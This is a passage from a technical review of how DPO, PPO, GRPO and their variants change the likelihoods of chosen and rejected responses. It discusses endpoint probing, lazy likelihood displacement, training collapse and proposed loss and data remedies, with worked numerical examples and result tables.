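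Qi and colleagues then looked for the updates that caused the collapse. Starting from a version with importance sampling but no clip, which collapsed too, they blocked only penalties on tokens whose probability was at least 0.5 lower in the trainer than in the sampler. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them kept training stable. Training was still unstable when they blocked only the penalties with a gap of at least 0.8. They suggest that harshly penalising a token to which the model assigns high probability damages what the model has learned, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The experiment does show that negative gradients on a very small number of tokens can destabilise on-policy training, and that the sampler may have given those tokens a high probability.

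## PPO and GRPO measured against DPO

The arithmetic of one update suggests that PPO pushes unlikely tokens down more gently than DPO does, but it doesn't show the cumulative effect over a training run. Wang and colleagues measured that effect with a method they call endpoint probing. Their 2026 revision, retitled *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, adds GRPO and several other methods and narrows one of the main claims about DPO.

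### Endpoint probing

The probe works backwards from a finished run. The final model answers a set of prompts, and these answers become fixed targets, the endpoints. Wang and colleagues then return to earlier checkpoints and work out whether an update there would make the endpoints more or less likely. For any part of the training loss, the score is an inner product of two gradients:

score = ∇(endpoint loss) · ∇(that part of the training loss)

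The endpoint loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the final model's answers. A small gradient descent step on the chosen part of the training loss lowers the endpoint loss by about the step size times the score, so a positive score means this part was moving the model towards the answers it eventually gave.

The scores for the parts of a loss add up to the score for the whole. Suppose at some checkpoint the terms that raise likelihoods score +4.0 and the terms that lower them score −4.2. The whole loss scores −0.2, so the update seems to have almost no effect on the endpoints, even though each group of terms has a large effect on its own. Wang and colleagues also report the lengths of the gradients and the cosine between them, which distinguishes a weak gradient from a badly aligned one.

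Their main experiments started from Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned on UltraChat. They trained one copy with DPO on the recorded UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with a beta of 0.1. They trained another with PPO on the UltraFeedback prompts, where the model wrote one response to each prompt and a separate reward model scored it. They evaluated the final models' answers to helpfulness prompts from Anthropic-HH, choosing the most likely token at every step.

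Each run ends with a different model and so has its own endpoints, which means the sizes of scores can't be compared across runs. For example, a score of 3 under DPO and a score of 1 under PPO don't show that DPO pushes three times as hard. It is more useful to compare the two halves of one loss, or the signs of the scores that different methods produce.

### DPO's two halves change roles

The full DPO loss scored well above zero throughout the Pythia run, but neither of its two halves did. At the start, the push up on chosen responses moved the model towards the endpoints, while the push down on rejected responses moved it away. The downward push began moving the model towards the endpoints around step 3,500, and after about step 5,500 the upward push moved it away. Qwen3-1.7B went through the same reversal between steps 120 and 150 of a run with much larger batches. The reversal remained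 when Wang and colleagues replaced the endpoints for Qwen with answers sampled at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7.

The 2025 version presented this as a general account of DPO. The revision adds a second set of endpoints, built from held-out UltraFeedback prompts. It claims the late change of role only for out-of-distribution endpoints, which are answers to prompts from a dataset the model didn't train on. So the push on rejected responses shapes answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and only late in training.

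Wang and colleagues found that the upward and downward gradients stayed within the same order of magnitude for the whole run, so the downward push did not take over, even though its gradient grows while the other shrinks. This is evidence against the 3D-properties account, in which an exploding gradient on the rejected response overwhelms the gradient on the chosen one.

Their explanation is that the chosen responses are useful targets early on, but the model eventually overfits to them. They argue that pushing down rejected responses then helps more, because the squeezing effect moves probability to other answers that are already likely under the model, and many of these are good by that stage. The first part is plausible, but the second is an assumption they take from Ren and Sutherland, and the probe does not measure it.

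A negative score doesn't mean that a component is harmful. When Wang and colleagues removed the downward push from the first 3,000 steps, the model won fewer comparisons against its fine-tuned starting point. Continuing from step 6,000 with the downward push alone also lowered the win rate. Both experiments removed the component that was working against the endpoints, and without it the run ended at a different and apparently worse point.

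### PPO and GRPO keep the halves opposed

Under PPO, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage moved the model towards the endpoints at every checkpoint, and lowering the probability of tokens with a negative advantage moved it away. The two contributions nearly cancelled, so the whole loss scored close to zero, and slightly below zero on Pythia, even though the gradients of both halves were substantial.

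Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Gemma4-E4B to call software functions, Qwen3.5-9B to handle retail customers over several turns, and Qwen3-0.6B to solve maths problems. The signs were the same in all three settings, with the upward half pointing towards the endpoints and the downward half pointing away from them.

The 2025 version classified methods by the score of the whole loss. A consistently positive score meant supervised learning with a stable target, and a score that was near zero, negative or fluctuating around zero meant reinforcement learning. By this test, DPO was supervised learning and PPO was reinforcement learning. The newer GRPO runs are harder to classify. On maths, the whole loss scored positive at every checkpoint, but its score was small compared with those of its two halves, so the run meets both descriptions. The sign of a small total depends on the exact balance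 between two large opposing terms, so I would not use it to distinguish between kinds of learning.

Wang and colleagues think the downward pushes help the model explore, because they keep it from settling on the answers that currently score best. They tested this by leaving tokens out of PPO's loss. Dropping the third of tokens with the largest absolute advantages, which were negative on average, lowered the final quality. Dropping the middle third, whose advantages were positive on average, made training unstable, so stability in this test depended on the moderate upward pushes.

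In the 2025 version, batches with extremely large gradients were rare under both methods, but when they occurred, the whole loss usually had a strongly negative score. A single such step could undo the progress of many ordinary ones, which is a good reason for the common practice of clipping the gradient norm.

### From one step to a whole run

The squeezing effect describes a single training step. In the revised paper, Wang and colleagues object to using it to explain the outcome of a whole run, because the direction of a local effect can change during training. If the model's most likely answer at step 1,000 differs from its most likely answer at step 5,000, the early updates were squeezing probability towards an answer that the final model doesn't give. The PPO and GRPO results fit this objection, since their negative updates consistently moved the models away from the endpoints of training.

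However, the effect can persist. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is meant to make a model forget particular answers, and its basic form contains only downward pushes. Wang and colleagues applied it to Llama3.2-3B for 70 updates on 200 answers. The score was positive at every checkpoint they tested, so the pushes accumulated in a consistent direction even without chosen responses to supply one. But the cosine between the two gradients drifted towards zero, and a longer run might have lost that direction.

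The probe is itself a one-step approximation, applied at scattered points along a run. Its error for a single step is bounded:

|actual fall in endpoint loss − η × score| ≤ ½·H·η²·‖g‖²

Here η is the step size, g is the gradient of the training loss, and H limits how quickly the endpoint gradient can change. The sign is reliable when the score's magnitude exceeds ½·H·η·‖g‖². The total scores for PPO and GRPO are near zero, where the sign is least reliable. The separate halves were much larger, so their signs deserve more confidence.

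The score could change sign and change back between checkpoints. Wang and colleagues derive conditions under which it can't, but acknowledge that they haven't shown their runs meet them. This is harder to guarantee for PPO and GRPO because every new batch of responses changes the loss. The probe also uses plain gradients, whereas the runs used AdamW, which adds momentum and rescales each weight's update. The probe covers only the clipped part of PPO's loss, so the scores omit any separate KL term.

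### Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO

Comparisons of finished models mostly favour PPO. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-33B with each method to write Chinese poems and slogans, then used fixed rules to score about 1,000 test outputs for each task. Classical Chinese poems suit this scoring because they must follow strict rules for length, rhyme and tone.

| | Starting model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
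| Poem: number of rows | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Poem: words per row | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Poem: rhythm | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Poem: tone pattern | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Poem: title | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Slogan: word count | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Slogan: content | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

PPO leads on six of the seven measures. The leads of 0.02 to 0.04 are small, and the clearest difference is in the titles. DPO also improved every measure, so there is no sign of collapse here.

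Yan and colleagues attribute PPO's lead largely to its not having the 3D-properties. They argue that the loss for training a reward model has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to the two responses' scores, whereas DPO's derivatives with respect to the two responses' probabilities differ in size. But the two calculations use different variables. DPO uses the same loss as the reward model, with implicit rewards in place of scores, so its derivatives with respect to the implicit rewards are also equal and opposite. The argument also covers only the reward model, not PPO's later updates to the language model, which follow a different formula.

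They also compared DPO with reward-model training on the same preference data. The reward model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs rose smoothly, while DPO's fluctuated. The fluctuation is a sign of noisier training, but not of instability.

Xu and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2024, on models that are now old. On conversations from Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 rated the answers of a PPO-trained Llama 2 7B better than those of a DPO-trained version 42% of the time and worse 30% of the time, with ties for the rest. The gap was far larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After one epoch of DPO it solved none, and many of its programs were meaningless.

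PPO needed careful tuning to do this well. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, the fine-tuned 34B model passed 38.6%. Basic PPO with a batch size of 64 cut this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the model in training raised it to 44.4%. Untuned PPO can therefore make a model lose earlier abilities too, even when the reward comes from running the code.

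### Separating the loss from the data

A comparison of the standard versions can't show whether PPO's lead comes from its loss or from the texts it trains on. Xu and colleagues went some way towards separating the two with iterative DPO. In each round the model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs, with the latest model as the new reference. They tested it on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness:

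| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
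| PPO from the general model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Changing the starting model and the data raised DPO's share of safe answers from 55% to nearly 100%, with no change to its loss. PPO also reached nearly 100%, starting from the general model and without those changes. Iterative DPO still scored far below PPO on helpfulness.

On Anthropic-HH, iterative DPO, which trains on new responses, closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. An independent reward model scored DPO's answers at 0.611, iterative DPO's at 0.678 and PPO's at 0.718. Iterative DPO also replaced the dataset's human labels with a reward model's, so the gain could have come from either the new responses or the new labels.

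Training on new responses didn't make DPO work well for code. Iterative DPO passed 34.2% of the introductory APPS problems, below the 38.6% of its starting model, and 3.2% of the CodeContests problems. The test cases gave it nearly perfect labels, so bad labels can't explain the failure. However, its data weren't purely on-policy, because Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution as the chosen response when none of the model's five attempts at an APPS problem was correct.

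Endpoint probing separates the methods in a different way. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with online DPO, which samples two new responses to each prompt before every update and has a reward model rank them. They also probed on-policy distillation, in which a student model trains on its own responses and each token's advantage is a teacher model's log-probability for it minus the student's.

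| Method | Training texts | Upward half moves the model | Downward half moves the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Recorded pairs | Towards endpoints, later away | Away, later towards |
| Online DPO | New responses | Towards endpoints, later away | Away, later towards |
| PPO | New responses | Towards endpoints | Away |
| GRPO | New responses | Towards endpoints | Away |
| On-policy distillation | New responses | Towards endpoints, away at the end | Towards |

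Online DPO resembles ordinary DPO rather than PPO, and on-policy distillation resembles neither. The roles of the two halves therefore seem to depend more on the loss and the source of its feedback than on where the responses came from.

The online DPO result comes from one run. Wang and colleagues sampled 500 pairs from the completed run and used the same pairs to probe every checkpoint. At step 30, most of those pairs came from later versions of the model, and at step 240 most came from earlier ones. Although the training was on-policy, the probe therefore mostly measured off-policy gradients, which could explain some of the resemblance to ordinary DPO.

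On-policy data improve DPO in some tasks but don't make it equivalent to PPO. In Yan and colleagues' maths experiments, the chosen response became less likely even when DPO used on-policy data.

A more direct comparison would plot the log-likelihoods of the same preference pairs under both methods, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues include such a plot for PPO. The KL bound also applies to PPO, so a fall in log-likelihood under DPO doesn't by itself prove that DPO has a defect that PPO lacks.

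### How GRPO scores a response

For each prompt, GRPO has the model write a group of responses, often eight or more, and each receives a reward r. In maths and programming this is commonly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so no human preferences enter at all. The advantage of a response is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the response gets this same advantage. With right-or-wrong rewards and eight responses, the values are:

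| Correct responses | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so if seven of eight responses are correct, the wrong one gets a push seven times as strong as each of the others. If all eight are correct, or all are wrong, the group has no effect on the model.

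*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that with such rewards GRPO amounts to preference optimisation between a group of correct responses and a group of wrong ones. This is a good reason to look for likelihood displacement in GRPO as well as in DPO.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng and colleagues found a milder version of the effect and named it lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a correct response y+ when

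log π_after(y+ | x) < log π_before(y+ | x) + ε

where ε is zero or a small positive number. With ε at zero, the response has to lose likelihood. With ε at 0.5 nats, a response that goes from −100 to −99.7 also counts, because training on a correct answer should have raised it by more.

For each question, they had the model write eight responses, and they kept the question only if some were correct and some wrong. They then made a single GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-likelihood of the correct responses, and reset the model before the next question. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH dataset, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME competition problems.

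In all three models, the correct responses to some questions barely gained likelihood. In the DeepSeek model, the correct responses to a significant share of the questions lost likelihood. The model had just sampled these responses, so this can happen even with on-policy sampling.

To test whether negative gradients were responsible, Deng and colleagues repeated the updates with all negative advantages set to zero. The log-likelihoods of correct responses then rose much more, several times as much for many of the worst-affected questions. But with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, correct responses to some questions gained less without the negative gradients, so pushing down a wrong response can evidently raise the likelihood of a correct one as well as lower it.

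The worst-affected questions tended to have wrong responses that were nearly right. One response from Qwen2.5-0.5B was mostly correct, and another reached the right answer but put it in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token in such a response equally, including tokens in steps that a correct solution would share.

The theory follows the one that Razin and colleagues developed for DPO, with the same simplified model of free hidden embeddings. Apart from a term for the token unembeddings, a correct response gains less as this quantity grows:

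p⁻·Σ α⁻·(h⁺ · h⁻) − p⁺·Σ α⁺·(h⁺ · h⁺′)

The first sum compares the correct response's hidden embeddings, h⁺, with those of the wrong responses, and the second compares them with those of all the correct responses. The weights p⁻ and p⁺ are the sizes of the advantages in the table above, and each α measures how similar the prediction errors at two positions are. A wrong response whose embeddings and prediction errors are similar to the correct response's does the most to hold down that correct response's likelihood.

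The sampled correct responses can lose likelihood without the model becoming less likely to answer correctly. Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the first two are correct. Averaged over the model's samples, pushing up the correct answers with a strength of 1 shifts the three logits by +0.15, +0.10 and −0.25, and pushing down the wrong answer with the same strength shifts them by the same amounts. For a single question, both halves of the update therefore raise the total probability of a correct answer on average. Eight long responses are far too few to reproduce that average, so the sampled correct responses can lose likelihood while unsampled correct ones gain it.

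By the same calculation, the GRPO loss alone doesn't force its two halves to oppose each other when rewards are simply right or wrong. The opposite signs that Wang and colleagues found in the GRPO probes must therefore also depend on how training samples responses and weights different questions.

Deng and colleagues removed the negative gradients from GRPO by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH with positive advantages only. This raised the likelihood of correct responses more than ordinary GRPO did, but the model's average performance was 1.3% lower. The refusal experiments with DPO had likewise shown that a model with a better likelihood curve can still be the worse model.

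### Collapse in search agents

One update per question can't show whether lazy displacement builds up into instability. Search agents are a harder test because they write queries, read the results and continue from there, often several times in one response. *On GRPO Collapse in Search-R1* (2025) describes training runs with such agents in which the likelihood of both correct and wrong responses stagnated, then declined steadily, and finally fell fast as training collapsed.

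The paper's explanation is a feedback loop. As responses become less likely, their tokens have larger gradients, and the larger updates lower the likelihoods further. This agrees with the softmax arithmetic. The likelihoods declined before the collapse, so the likelihood curve would have served as an early warning in this case. That order doesn't prove that the decline caused the collapse, since a growing mismatch between sampler and trainer could produce both.

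### Changes at a few positions

Successful training with checkable rewards barely changes most of the model's predictions. Next-token probabilities stayed almost the same at over 83% of token positions under DAPO and over 98% under SimpleRL, two training recipes built on GRPO.

If the trained model behaves much as before at 98% of positions, it behaves noticeably differently at about 20 positions in a 1,000-token solution. If the solution's log-likelihood falls by 20 nats, all of it at those positions, each loses 1 nat on average. A 1-nat loss cuts a token's probability by almost two thirds, but averaged over the whole response, the fall is only 0.02 nats per token. A curve of average log-likelihood can therefore look flat even when the model's predictions change substantially at the few positions that determine how a solution continues.

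## Changes to loss and data, and what they do to the curves

Most of the proposed remedies for likelihood displacement change one term of the DPO loss. Let Δ+ and Δ− stand for Δ(y+) and Δ(y−), the changes in the two log-likelihoods relative to the reference model. Four of the remedies then compare with DPO as follows:

| Method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β·Δ+ − β·Δ−) |
| DPOP | −log σ(β·Δ+ − β·Δ− − λ·max(0, −β·Δ+)) |
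| IPO | (Δ+ − Δ− − 1/(2β))² |
| DPO-Shift | −log σ(β·Δ+ − f·β·Δ−) |
| SquaredPO | −log σ(β·e^(−Δ+)·Δ+ − β·e^(−Δ−)·Δ−) |

The developer chooses λ, which is positive, and f, which normally lies between 0 and 1.

Take a pair whose chosen response has lost 20 nats and whose rejected response has lost 50, with a beta of 0.1. The pushes below are the derivatives of each loss with respect to the two log-likelihoods:

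| Method | Loss | Push on chosen | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.049 | Up, 0.005 | Down, 0.005 |
| DPOP with λ = 1 | 0.313 | Up, 0.054 | Down, 0.027 |
| IPO | 625 | Down, 50 | Up, 50 |
| DPO-Shift with f = 0.75 | 0.160 | Up, 0.015 | Down, 0.011 |

DPO has almost finished with this pair, while DPOP and DPO-Shift go back to work on it and favour the chosen response. IPO's target gap is 5 nats and the actual gap is 30, so IPO pushes the chosen response further down. (Its loss has a different scale, so only the directions are comparable.)

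### Supporting the chosen response

Pal and colleagues proposed DPOP in *Smaug*. It adds a penalty to DPO while the chosen response is below its reference likelihood. The penalty multiplies the upward push by 1 + λ relative to the downward one, which makes it easier for the chosen response to rise under the entanglement condition. But the penalty also lowers the number inside the sigmoid, which strengthens both pushes. In the example, DPOP pushes the rejected response down nearly six times as hard as DPO does, although that response has already lost 50 nats. Once the chosen response is back at its reference likelihood, the penalty is zero and DPOP is identical to DPO.

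DPOP should keep the chosen response's probability from falling without raising it much. Cho and colleagues saw this in a toy task with four prompts and four responses to each. For one prompt, the chosen response ended with almost the same probability it had under the reference model. Like DPO, DPOP also failed to keep the probability of some responses low when they appeared in no preference pair.

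The other way to support the chosen response is to add an SFT term, −α·log π(y+), to the DPO loss. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models trained this way. Their developers wanted to preserve the desired formatting and stop the chosen response's log-probability from dropping.

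With α at 1, the SFT term makes the upward push on the example pair about 210 times as strong as the downward one, so the update is almost pure SFT. In the small Qwen model that Cho and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on 1% of a dataset, this loss drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and that of the rejected ones towards 0. The model moved far from the reference model, whereas with DPOP it stayed close. That many passes over so little data would exaggerate any overfitting, but given the imbalance between the two pushes, α probably needs to be set carefully in shorter runs too.

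Cho and colleagues also compared the methods on IFEval, the instruction-following test, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |

DPOP's lead on IFEval disappears with the larger model, and the SFT term helps on IFEval but not in maths. With 541 test items, sampling error alone is around two points, so none of the IFEval differences is convincing. The researchers who ran these tests developed neither method, but they were promoting a rival one.

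The evidence for the SFT term is stronger in the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, where it stopped the loss of refusals.

### A finite target for the margin

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to stop the margin from growing without limit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO starts from an objective in which a response's reward is the probability that a labeller prefers it to one from a fixed source. The objective subtracts a KL penalty, as RLHF does.

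Suppose the fixed source produces the two responses of a pair equally often, and labellers always prefer y+. Then y+ wins 75% of its comparisons with responses from the source, because it wins all of those against y− and half of those against itself. Likewise, y− wins 25%. In the best model, the log-ratio gap between y+ and y− is the difference in reward, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, divided by beta. The target is therefore 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at a beta of 0.1.

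IPO's reversed push on the example pair may do less harm than it seems to. If the chosen response's log-likelihood fell because its gradient overlaps strongly with the rejected response's, reversing both pushes should raise it again, at least to first order. But IPO's loss doesn't specifically reward this recovery, because it depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-likelihood. A pair meets the target exactly if the chosen response has lost 20 nats and the rejected one 25, or if the chosen response has lost none and the rejected one 5.

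IPO's single target has a drawback, since pairs differ in how clear the preference is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO damps the signal from easy pairs and amplifies it for hard ones. IPO's target margin in implicit reward is always 0.5, whereas DPO's best margin is 2.9 if 95% of labellers would pick y+ and 0.2 if only 55% would. The amplification depends on having one label per pair. If the data recorded many labellers' choices, IPO's best margin for the 55% case would shrink to 0.05.

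A finite target can also leave a wrong ranking in place. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's target for the log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses is the reference model's log-ratio plus a constant. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 nats higher than the chosen one, a model with zero IPO loss at a beta of 0.1 still puts it 15 nats higher.

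Implementations of IPO also differ in how they compute the log-likelihood gap, which makes beta hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues used summed log-likelihoods, whereas Yuan and colleagues analysed a version that uses per-token averages. For two 100-token responses, a target of 5 nats per token would mean a total gap of 500 nats, which would barely constrain the model.

### Weakening the push on the rejected response

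DPO-Shift leaves the target infinite but gives the rejected response less weight, set by a factor f below 1. When the log-likelihoods of both responses fall by the same amount, DPO's loss stays the same, but DPO-Shift's loss rises, which penalizes the shared fall. If f were above 1, the loss would drop instead, and training could keep lowering it simply by making both responses less likely.

Yang and colleagues increased the weight of the rejected term by 5% (f = 1.05) on Llama 3-8B, and the model quickly began to write unreadable text. They hadn't set out to study instability and report only this one case, but it is among the clearest examples of a negative gradient causing a collapse.

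For f below 1, they derived the effect of a single step. Apart from positive factors, the changes relative to DPO are

extra rise of the chosen response = (1 − f)·(g+·g−)

extra growth of the gap = (1 − f)·(g+·g− − ‖g−‖²)

where g+ and g− are again the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. Yang and colleagues computed both quantities for the UltraFeedback test pairs, using the fine-tuned Llama model. The first was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, and the second was negative for 81.7%. For most pairs, then, a smaller f buys a higher chosen likelihood at the cost of a smaller margin. For more than a quarter of them, weakening the downward push would actually lower the chosen response.

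The same trade-off appeared over whole runs. As f fell from 0.95 to 0.5, the chosen likelihoods rose and the model ranked fewer test pairs correctly. At f = 0.99, the chosen likelihoods were visibly higher than under DPO, and the ranking accuracy had hardly changed.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* makes the weight depend on the pair:

loss = −log σ(β·Δ+ − g·β·Δ−), where g = σ(α·(s − τ))

Here s measures the current probability of the rejected response, τ is a threshold and α sets how sharply the gate closes. One version sets s to the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, τ to 0.1 and α to 50. Suppose the rejected response in the example has 50 tokens and started at −100 nats. Its geometric mean token probability was then 0.135, and g was 0.85. At −150 nats, the mean is 0.05 and g is 0.075. The pushes become 0.084 up and 0.006 down, so training mainly restores the chosen response's probability.

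The other version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with a threshold of 0.005. Its g can't go below 0.44, so the gate never closes much more than halfway.

Both versions were compared with older remedies on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. The table gives changes in nats relative to the SFT model. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

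| Method | Gap between the pair | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate using the mean | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate using the 10th percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

IPO and Cal-DPO remove most of the fall without a gate. DPO-Shift barely helps, which is odd because the percentile gate is close to DPO-Shift with an f of about 0.5 whenever the rejected response contains enough improbable tokens. The DPO-Shift run probably used an f close to 1. If so, the comparison is between a weak reduction in the weight and a strong one, and it gives little evidence about whether the weight needs to vary from pair to pair.

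Gating raised the likelihood of chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, though in some of them plain DPO had lowered it little or not at all. With LLaMA-7B, plain DPO lowered the log-likelihood of chosen responses by only 0.06 nats on Anthropic-HH and raised it by 1.13 nats on UltraFeedback.

The evidence on quality is thin. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models' answers in all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%, but the comparisons used just 30 prompts. A single win rate from 30 independent judgements has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the comparisons aren't independent because they share the prompts. The paper leaves standard benchmarks to future work.

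Bounded-DPO, which Cho and colleagues designed, caps the rejected response's contribution. It replaces the rejected response's probability under the model in training with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. In the notation used here, Δ− becomes

log(λ·e^(Δ−) + 1 − λ)

With λ at 0.5, this cannot go below −0.69, however far the rejected response's probability falls. For the example pair, the number inside the sigmoid drops from 3 to −1.9, and nearly all the remaining push goes to the chosen response. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability.

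Bounded-DPO scored highest in the paper's tests, with 27.15 and 74.28 on IFEval and 29.95 on GSM8K. Nobody else seems to have tested it on comparable tasks.

Sharpness-aware minimisation has the same aim but leaves the loss as it is.

### Changing the reference or the regulariser

SimPO drops the reference model and compares the chosen and rejected responses by beta times their average log-probability per token. The reference model affects only the size of DPO's gradient, so removing it matters less than the length normalisation. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 150, the upward push on each chosen token's log-probability is 1.5 times the downward push on each rejected token's. If the lengths are swapped, it is two thirds.

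Pipano and colleagues describe SimPO as DPO with a different beta for each response, set by the response's length and constant for the whole run. This length adjustment helps with the pairs in which displacement tends to be worst, since long rejected responses go with high CHES scores. It didn't prevent displacement in the TL;DR runs by Yuan and colleagues, where the averages for both chosen and rejected responses fell.

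In SquaredPO, their own method, the beta changes as the model does. They looked for a replacement for the KL penalty that wouldn't favour lower probabilities for the recorded responses. The replacements they considered have the form

Σ π_ref(y)·f(t), where t = π(y) / π_ref(y)

For the KL divergence, f(t) is t·log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e. The proof that recorded responses can lose at least one nat of log-probability comes from this minimum. Pipano and colleagues show that a replacement for f must satisfy two conditions. Its slope must go to minus infinity as t approaches zero, or the derivation of a DPO-like loss fails. Its lowest point must be at t = 1 or above, or the same fall in probability can follow.

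The paper uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. This function isn't convex. Earlier work required convexity, but the paper proves that it is unnecessary. The paper's second condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but the paper doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

The resulting loss multiplies beta by e^(−Δ), so a response's beta grows as its likelihood falls. Pipano and colleagues expect this to counteract a fall in the chosen response's likelihood. Once that response has lost 3 nats of log-likelihood, the margin changes 80 times as much per nat as it did at the start.

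But the rejected response's beta grows in the same way, and this probably explains more of the effect. If the chosen response hasn't moved and beta is 0.01, as in the paper's runs, SquaredPO reaches a margin of 3 once the rejected response has lost a little over 4 nats, while DPO reaches it only after a loss of 300. The pair therefore stops contributing much to training long before the rejected response has fallen far. In the pair that has lost 20 and 50 nats, SquaredPO's margin is so large that the loss no longer pushes either response, so it wouldn't reverse the drop at that stage.

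The formula also has an odd effect on responses that become more likely. Δ·e^(−Δ) peaks at Δ = 1 and then declines, so once a response has gained more than one nat, SquaredPO pushes its likelihood back down if it was chosen and further up if it was rejected. The effect on rejected responses could matter in runs where both responses become more likely, as they did with Mistral on TL;DR.

Chosen responses still lost likelihood on average, but much less than under DPO, as intended, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the chosen responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch on TL;DR, only 4.21% fell in each of the next three epochs, compared with 99.63% under DPO. For the Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the figure was 1.64%, compared with 35.57% under DPO.

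The summaries didn't get worse either. GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's 50.8% of the time after one epoch, 50.6% after two and 51.0% after four, without the steady decline seen under DPO. But a 51% win rate means that four epochs of training had hardly improved the summaries. After one epoch, before DPO had done any damage, the two methods scored almost the same on general benchmarks, with 29.2% and 29.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after adjusting for length, and 7.92 and 7.93 on MT-Bench.

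Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so tuning might improve its first-epoch results. They seem to be the only group to have tested SquaredPO. All their runs trained a small set of added weights (LoRA), and they measured quality only on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Changing the data

To reduce the squeezing effect, Ren and Sutherland proposed fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, without changing the DPO loss. The effect is strongest when training lowers the probability of responses that are already improbable, and fine-tuning on the rejected responses first makes them more probable.

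In the four-token example, pushing down token 4 at a probability of 0.01 raised only token 1. Suppose SFT first raises token 4 to 0.30 and shrinks the others in proportion, to 0.49, 0.14 and 0.064. The collision probability is now 0.359. Another token gains probability if its own probability plus token 4's exceeds this value. Even for the least likely token, the sum is 0.364, so a small push down on token 4 raises all three of the others.

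*Gradient-Gated DPO* tested the extra fine-tuning independently on Pythia-410M, with discouraging results. The log-likelihood of chosen responses fell by 12.2 nats with the extra fine-tuning and 11.9 without it. That of unrelated responses fell somewhat less with it, by 20.3 nats instead of 27.6. These figures could understate the benefit if each run is measured against its own SFT model, because the extra fine-tuning may have raised the responses' starting likelihood. Adding the percentile gate turned the chosen responses' loss into a gain of 1.2 nats, so the two remedies can work together, at least in a small model.

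Other changes to the data are meant to avoid pairs that harm training. Filtering by CHES score prevented the loss of refusals in small models, and on-policy pairs improved DPO on some tasks but not all.

### Whether a higher chosen likelihood means a better model

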